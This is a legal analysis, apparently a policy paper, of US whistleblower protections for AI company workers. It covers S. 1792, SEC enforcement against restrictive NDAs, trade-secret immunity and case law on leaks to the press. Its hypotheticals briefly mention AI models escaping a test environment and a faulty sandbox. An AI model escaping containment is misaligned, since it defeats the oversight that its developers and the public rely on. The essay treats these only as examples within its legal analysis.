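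The SEC can find a violation without evidence that an agreement stopped anyone from reporting. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) concerned separation agreements signed by about 148 departing employees of the shoe retailer. The agreements let them file complaints with the SEC and take part in its investigations, but made them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the clause, and of no attempt by Foot Locker to enforce it. It still found a violation, because the employees had to forgo possible awards in exchange for severance pay. Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings and paid $148,000.

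Only the SEC can bring a case under the rule, so its effect depends on how actively the agency enforces it. The SEC lists five cases over impeding reports in fiscal 2023 and 11 in fiscal 2024, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as a record. In one of the 2024 cases, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over confidentiality agreements with its clients.

Enforcement then slowed sharply. The SEC brought two more cases by mid-January 2025. Foot Locker's settlement in May 2026 was the first since then, and the first under the SEC's current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes the penalty as significantly lower than many earlier ones. Some of the slowdown probably reflects a wider decline in SEC enforcement. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just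 Not This One* (2026) reports that actions of all kinds fell to 348 in fiscal 2026.

Debevoise calculates Foot Locker's penalty at $1,000 per agreement and suggests this rate could become a benchmark. At that rate, an AI company that had made 1,000 people sign an illegal clause would pay $1 million, about half the value of the equity that Kokotajlo alone stood to lose by refusing to sign OpenAI's terms.

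### Silencing agreements at AI companies

OpenAI's agreements have already led to a complaint under the SEC's rules. In 2024, whistleblowers represented by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto told the SEC that the company's employment agreements did four things:

- banned disparagement without an exception for reports to the SEC
- required the company's consent before an employee disclosed confidential information to federal authorities
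- imposed confidentiality on agreements that themselves violated securities law
- made employees give up whistleblower awards

This account comes from the complainants' lawyers. If it is accurate, the complaint looks strong on two points, because the consent requirement resembles the one in Guggenheim's manual and the award waiver resembles Foot Locker's. Their firm reports that OpenAI claims to have addressed the problem with its NDAs. The SEC had announced no settlement with OpenAI by the time Foot Locker settled, nearly two years after the complaint against OpenAI became public.

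An agreement can discourage people from reporting even if no court would enforce it. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found in March 2026 that sweeping NDAs have this effect because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable.

S. 1792 would do little to stop companies from using NDAs that discourage reporting. Its rights and remedies "may not be waived or altered" by contract, so an engineer who signed an NDA and then wrote to Congress could still bring a retaliation claim. But the company could keep asking new employees to sign the same NDA, and the bill gives no agency the power to fine it for doing so. An engineer who kept quiet because of the NDA would have no claim, since the company would not have retaliated.

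Gitau and colleagues want to add a clause modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17. The clause would forbid employers to impose or maintain any agreement that workers could reasonably understand as restricting protected reports. Unlike the SEC's rule, which binds everyone, it would bind only employers, but it would also cover reports to Congress and inside the company.

The proposal would also need someone to enforce it. If Congress placed the clause alongside the bill's ban on retaliation, workers could complain to the Labor Department, but reinstatement and back pay would not help someone who still has the job. The civil penalties that Gitau and colleagues propose separately would therefore matter more. The SEC's recent record suggests that an agency may use such a power heavily one year and hardly at all the next.

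### When an AI worker can already go to the SEC

An AI worker can use the SEC's program today if the report concerns a possible violation of securities law. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto give the example of a public or SEC-registered company that breaks those laws when it markets its technology to investors. A private company can also commit securities fraud when it sells shares. In 2022 the SEC charged David Hansen, a co-founder of a private technology company, with breaking Rule 21F-17. Hansen had cut off an employee's access to the company's computer systems after the employee raised concerns that the company was overstating its number of paying customers.

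The engineer's company might tell investors during a funding round that none of its models has escaped a test environment, when the engineer has records of two escapes. That claim could be securities fraud if it would matter to a reasonable investor. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would probably be too vague to be fraud. The engineer should report the false claim to the SEC in writing, ideally before raising it with a manager. To be eligible for an award, the engineer must file the SEC's tip form within 30 days of sending the information.

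An unpaid outside tester who found the same falsehood could also seek an award, and the developer could not lawfully use an access agreement to stop the tester from telling the SEC. But Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation applies only to employment, so it would not prevent the developer from cutting off the tester's access.

Rule 21F-17 protects only communications with the SEC about securities violations. An AI company could write an NDA that clearly exempts those communications but still forbids engineers from warning Congress that a model is dangerous.

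## Reports to lawyers, nonprofits, journalists and other outsiders

Under S. 1792, the engineer would still be protected for writing to Congress despite such an NDA, but the NDA could stop them from talking to almost anyone else. The bill's no-waiver clause covers only the "rights and remedies provided for in this section", and the bill gives workers no right to tell a nonprofit or a newspaper anything. If the engineer went to either, the company could fire them and perhaps sue them for breaking the NDA.

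The bill protects disclosures only to the recipients it lists, and it has no general phrase that a court could interpret to include others. Bullock and Arnold, who support the bill, expect it not to protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. The amendment to the defense bill probably has the same limit, since Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical.

The engineer's position therefore depends on who hears the warning about the sandbox, even if the warning itself stays the same.

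| Recipient | Would the bill protect the report? | Other law that might help |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's own lawyer | Not by itself | Attorney-client privilege; trade-secret immunity if the worker suspects a violation of law |
| Hotline that a contractor runs for the company | Probably | Some state whistleblower laws |
| Outside evaluator | Possibly, if the company pays the evaluator | Little |
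| State regulator | Probably | State whistleblower laws; trade-secret immunity if the worker suspects a violation of law |
| Journalist | No | Labor law, if workers act together over working conditions |
| Nonprofit intermediary | Unclear if it forwards the report to an official, otherwise no | Possibly trade-secret immunity, if it forwards a suspected violation of law |
| Outside expert who hears no confidential details | No | NDAs and trade-secret law generally don't cover public information |

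### The worker's own lawyer

The bill does not list lawyers as recipients, although a worker would usually be wise to see one before reporting. If the company fired the engineer just for consulting a lawyer, the engineer would have to argue that the meeting was a "lawful act" done "in providing information" to a listed recipient. That argument would be more convincing if a report soon followed. The engineer might also sue under state law for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, a fallback that Gantt, a Harvard law student, mentions for AI workers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, these protections vary widely by state, and even a lawyer often can't predict whether they will apply.

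Attorney-client privilege generally prevents a company from forcing an engineer or the engineer's lawyer to reveal their conversation, but it doesn't stop the company from firing the engineer. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, and the engineer could lose it by using a work laptop or email account to contact the lawyer.

The engineer may also need to reveal trade secrets, which are valuable because the company keeps them secret. The design of the sandbox could qualify. Since 2016, section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* has given people immunity from trade-secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or, directly or indirectly, to a government official. They must do so only to report or investigate what they suspect is a breach of the law. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity granted for first time under Defend Trade Secrets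 Act* reports that in 2018 a federal court in Pennsylvania applied the immunity to a dismissed manager whose former employer had accused her of disclosing trade secrets to her lawyer. A court order had required that disclosure, so the case is a weak guide to what a worker may hand over voluntarily.

The immunity in section 1833(b) does not clearly cover reports of a danger that breaks no law. S. 1792 would call a failure to respond to such a danger an "AI violation", but it would not make the failure illegal, so section 1833(b) probably would not cover the report. Because the bill protects only lawful acts of reporting, a company could argue that an engineer who gave its trade secrets even to a listed recipient, such as a senator, acted unlawfully and so was not protected. The engineer could reduce this risk by leaving out technical details that the senator doesn't need. It would also help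 to report a suspected violation of law along with the danger. This could be a violation of a state law such as California's SB 53, because section 1833(b) is not limited to federal law.

Section 1833(b) applies only to claims under trade-secret law. It does not expressly stop the company from suing over an NDA, and it does not prohibit firings.

### Hotlines, evaluators and state agencies

Some outsiders may count as working for the company. Besides supervisors, the bill covers reports to "another individual working for the employer" who the worker reasonably believes can investigate the misconduct or take other action to address it. Many companies pay an outside firm to answer their ethics hotline. The person who takes the call is arguably working for the company, and the worker could reasonably believe that this person helps address the misconduct by passing the complaint to the compliance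 department. An employer that had told staff to use the hotline would also struggle to argue that it was not an internal channel. The worker could avoid the question by sending the same report to a supervisor.

Reports to an outside evaluator are a harder case. An evaluator paid by the company to test its model arguably works for the company and has authority to discover problems, but an unpaid research partner probably does not. Paid evaluators may soon be more common. Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

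If briefing those auditors is part of the engineer's job, the company might argue that the engineer was only doing that job, not blowing the whistle. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), recommends that statutes rule out this argument. S. 1792 does not mention it.

A state regulator probably counts as a listed recipient, because it is a regulatory agency in the ordinary sense and the bill does not limit the agencies it lists to federal ones. An employer could argue that Congress would name state agencies if it meant to include them, as it did in section 1833(b) with "Federal, State, or local", but that argument is weaker.

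The same reasoning would be much less likely to cover a foreign body such as the EU's AI Office, which has its own channel for AI whistleblowers. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that "any court" in a law about people with convictions meant only American courts.

### Journalists

The leading case on press leaks under Sarbanes-Oxley began in 2007, when a Seattle Post-Intelligencer reporter contacted two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, to discuss the company's compliance with that law. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, both men eventually gave the reporter company information, and Boeing fired them after an investigation into the leak.

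Sarbanes-Oxley protects workers who "cause information to be provided" to officials as well as those who provide it themselves. The auditors argued that talking to a newspaper can count, because officials may read the story. The National Whistleblower Center supported them and told the court that judges and the Labor Department had accepted this argument under earlier laws, according to Whistleblower Network News' *NWC files brief arguing that SOX protects disclosures to the media*. In 1982, for example, a federal court in Kansas held that workplace-safety law protected an employee of a construction company who had spoken to a newspaper.

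The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California and Washington, rejected the argument in *Tides v. The Boeing Co* (Silverman, 2011). A three-judge panel held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects reports only to the three kinds of recipient it lists. According to Courthouse News, the judges called the auditors' reading "boundless" because it would cover any leak that might one day reach an official. The Los Angeles Times' *Two auditors not entitled to whistleblower protection, court rules* (2011) quotes the panel's view that Congress meant to protect reports to those "with the capacity or authority to act effectively" on them.

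S. 1792 has a similar list but lacks the phrase about causing information to be provided, so an engineer who went to a newspaper would have an even weaker case than the auditors did. Many of the largest AI companies are in California, where federal trial courts must follow *Tides* on Sarbanes-Oxley and would probably look to it when reading the bill.

Federal employees have much wider protection. In 2003, soon after the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned air marshals of a possible hijacking plot, a marshal named Robert MacLean learned that it was cancelling overnight missions to save money. He told a reporter, and the agency later fired him. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any disclosure" of a substantial and specific danger unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure or the information is classified. The TSA argued that its own regulations prohibited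 MacLean's disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that an agency's regulations do not count as "law" under the Act's exception, so the exception did not apply.

S. 1792 takes the phrase "substantial and specific danger" from the statute that protected MacLean but leaves out "any disclosure". Seyfarth, a law firm, notes that the Ninth Circuit drew the same contrast when it rejected the Boeing auditors' claim.

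The National Labor Relations Act might help some workers who talk to the press. It protects most private-sector employees, though not supervisors or independent contractors, when they act together over pay or working conditions. Engineers who jointly told a reporter that their exit agreements threatened their equity could have a good claim, but one engineer describing a faulty sandbox probably would not. In 1953, the Supreme Court let the broadcaster Jefferson Standard fire technicians who had publicly attacked its programs without connecting the criticism to their labor dispute.

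### Nonprofits and outside experts

Outside organizations can help a worker before a report reaches an official. Psst.org lets technology workers leave information in an encrypted online "safe" and can look for other workers with the same concern. The Signals Network helps whistleblowers find legal, psychological and media support. The AI Whistleblower Initiative directs workers to specialist lawyers, some of whom take cases for free. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote several of the proposals for strengthening the bill.

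If a lawyer at one of these organizations takes on the engineer as a client, attorney-client privilege applies as usual. Otherwise the engineer has told a third party, and the bill would not protect that conversation by itself.

It is harder to say whether the bill would protect the engineer once the nonprofit forwards the report. Suppose the nonprofit sends the engineer's written account to a Senate committee, and the company finds out and fires the engineer. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the engineer could argue that they caused the information to be provided. *Tides* would not settle the point, because the auditors in that case had not arranged for the newspaper to deliver anything to an official.

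S. 1792 has only the phrase "in providing information". An employer could compare this with the text of Sarbanes-Oxley in the U.S. Code and argue that Congress deliberately left out the other phrase. Grassley knew how to cover indirect reports. *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (Wilmoth, 2016) records that he and Senator Patrick Leahy offered the whistleblower amendment to that act, the source of the words "directly or indirectly" in section 1833(b). S. 1792 applies those words to retaliation but not to reports.

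The engineer could answer that people provide information whenever they arrange its delivery, as someone does by mailing a letter. The bill covers "any lawful act" done in providing information, which suggests that it protects more than the final handover. The missing phrase may also be an oversight. S. 1792 closely resembles the anti-money-laundering law, which also has only "in providing information", so the drafters may have copied the wording without thinking about intermediaries.

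A court could accept this argument if the engineer had told the nonprofit to deliver a particular report to a particular official. The argument would be much harder to accept if the nonprofit decided for itself whether to act and whom to tell. Until the nonprofit forwarded the report, the engineer would have provided nothing to any official, and a company that learned of the conversation before then could fire the engineer. Even after the report was forwarded, the company could argue that it fired the engineer for breaking the NDA by talking to the nonprofit, not for what reached the committee. Adding "cause information to be provided" to the bill would settle whether a forwarded report counts, but it would not protect the engineer before the report was forwarded.

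An outside expert can sometimes help without learning any secrets. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service lets workers put questions anonymously to independent experts whom the worker and the initiative choose together. Gitau and colleagues describe it as a way to ask about a concern "without revealing confidential information". The engineer might ask whether a sandbox with a certain kind of internet access is unsafe, without naming the company or model. The bill would not protect the question, but the engineer would need protection much less, since an ordinary NDA covers only confidential information and the company might never learn who asked. The expert's answer could also help show that the engineer's belief in the danger was reasonable. However, a very specific question could identify the person asking it, especially if only a few people work on the system.

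### Should the list stay closed?

The Institute for Law & AI argues that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would let companies obtain rivals' model weights by hiring their staff, and would give developers less reason to invest in research. Publishing details of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Another argument, from the Ninth Circuit's reasoning in *Tides*, is that outsiders usually cannot fix the problem.

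These reasons count more against protecting publication than against protecting confidential advice. A ban on firing the engineer for consulting a nonprofit would not permit anyone to copy model weights, because it would protect only lawful disclosures. But a nonprofit could leak what it heard or lose it to hackers, so Congress might reasonably expect it to meet security and confidentiality rules first.

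The main weakness of the closed list is that the officials on it may not know what to do with a report. The United States has no regulator dedicated to advanced AI. Hashim and colleagues describe three current proposals in Congress that would create one in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but none is law. In *Whistleblower Protections Comments*, submitted to a California working group, Bullock and Arnold (2025) warned that by default governments may have no clear chain of command for handling these disclosures, so officials could ignore critical information. They proposed a secure government hotline or office. Ganz and Koch call the belief that nobody will act "the primary deterrent" to whistleblowing, and want agencies that receive AI reports to have technical experts available.

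Even an expert regulator would not help an engineer who is unsure whether a problem is serious enough to report. Writing to a senator or the FBI is a large first step and hard to take back. The report could also easily be too vague about the danger for the bill to protect it. Outside advice could make the report more specific and more useful to the official who receives it, but the bill would not protect workers while they sought that advice.

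### Proposals to protect public disclosure

Gitau and colleagues, whose paper also comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative and CARMA, would protect workers who go public if any one of three conditions applies:

- The worker has already reported internally or externally, and nobody has taken adequate action within a reasonable period.
- The worker reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
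- The worker reasonably believes that reporting internally or externally would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The proposal excludes classified information. It also conflicts with a guide published the same month by Ganz and Koch, who wrote the proposal with two others. The guide recommends against protecting public disclosure because doing so is "unprecedented in the US". That claim is too broad, since the Whistleblower Protection Act covered MacLean's disclosure to a reporter, but such protection would be new for most private-sector workers.

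The proposal closely follows Article 15 of the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive, but the directive gives regulators a larger role. Under Article 15, a worker whose company did nothing about an internal report must generally report to a public authority before going public. The authority normally has three months to respond, or up to six in justified cases. The worker can skip this step if the danger to the public interest is imminent or obvious, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. Gitau and colleagues' first condition requires only an internal *or* external report, so an engineer whose manager had ignored a warning could go to a newspaper without trying a regulator. Their third condition is loose in the same way. Requiring workers to try a regulator first, except in an emergency or where that would be futile, would make the proposal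 easier to defend against the concern about trade secrets.

Neither text clearly covers a confidential report to an intermediary. The directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain, and Gitau and colleagues describe it as going to the press, the research community or the general public. An engineer whose warnings had failed might therefore be protected if they told a newspaper but not if they confidentially told Psst.org, even though the confidential report would put fewer secrets at risk. Congress could avoid this odd result with a separate clause protecting confidential communications seeking advice about a report or asking someone to deliver it.

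### The order that leaves a worker least exposed

If Congress passed S. 1792 as written, a worker who reported in the following order would have the fewest gaps in protection. This is an analysis of the bill's text, not legal advice.

1. Consult a lawyer who does not represent the company, using a personal device. An intermediary can suggest one without hearing any confidential details.
2. Put any technical questions to outside experts anonymously, and leave out confidential information.
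3. If the company may not know about the danger, tell a supervisor or the head of security in writing. This makes it easier to show later that the company failed to respond. A worker who also suspects securities fraud should write to the SEC before taking this step.
4. Report in writing to a federal agency or a member of Congress, either personally or through the lawyer. Describe both the danger and the company's response, with no more technical detail than the official needs. If the danger is urgent, do this on the same day as the internal report.
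5. Share confidential information with a nonprofit only after these reports, and only if the lawyer agrees. Go to a journalist last, if at all.

The earlier reports would remain protected after the worker spoke to a nonprofit or a journalist. But the company could try to prove that it would have fired the worker for that conversation alone.
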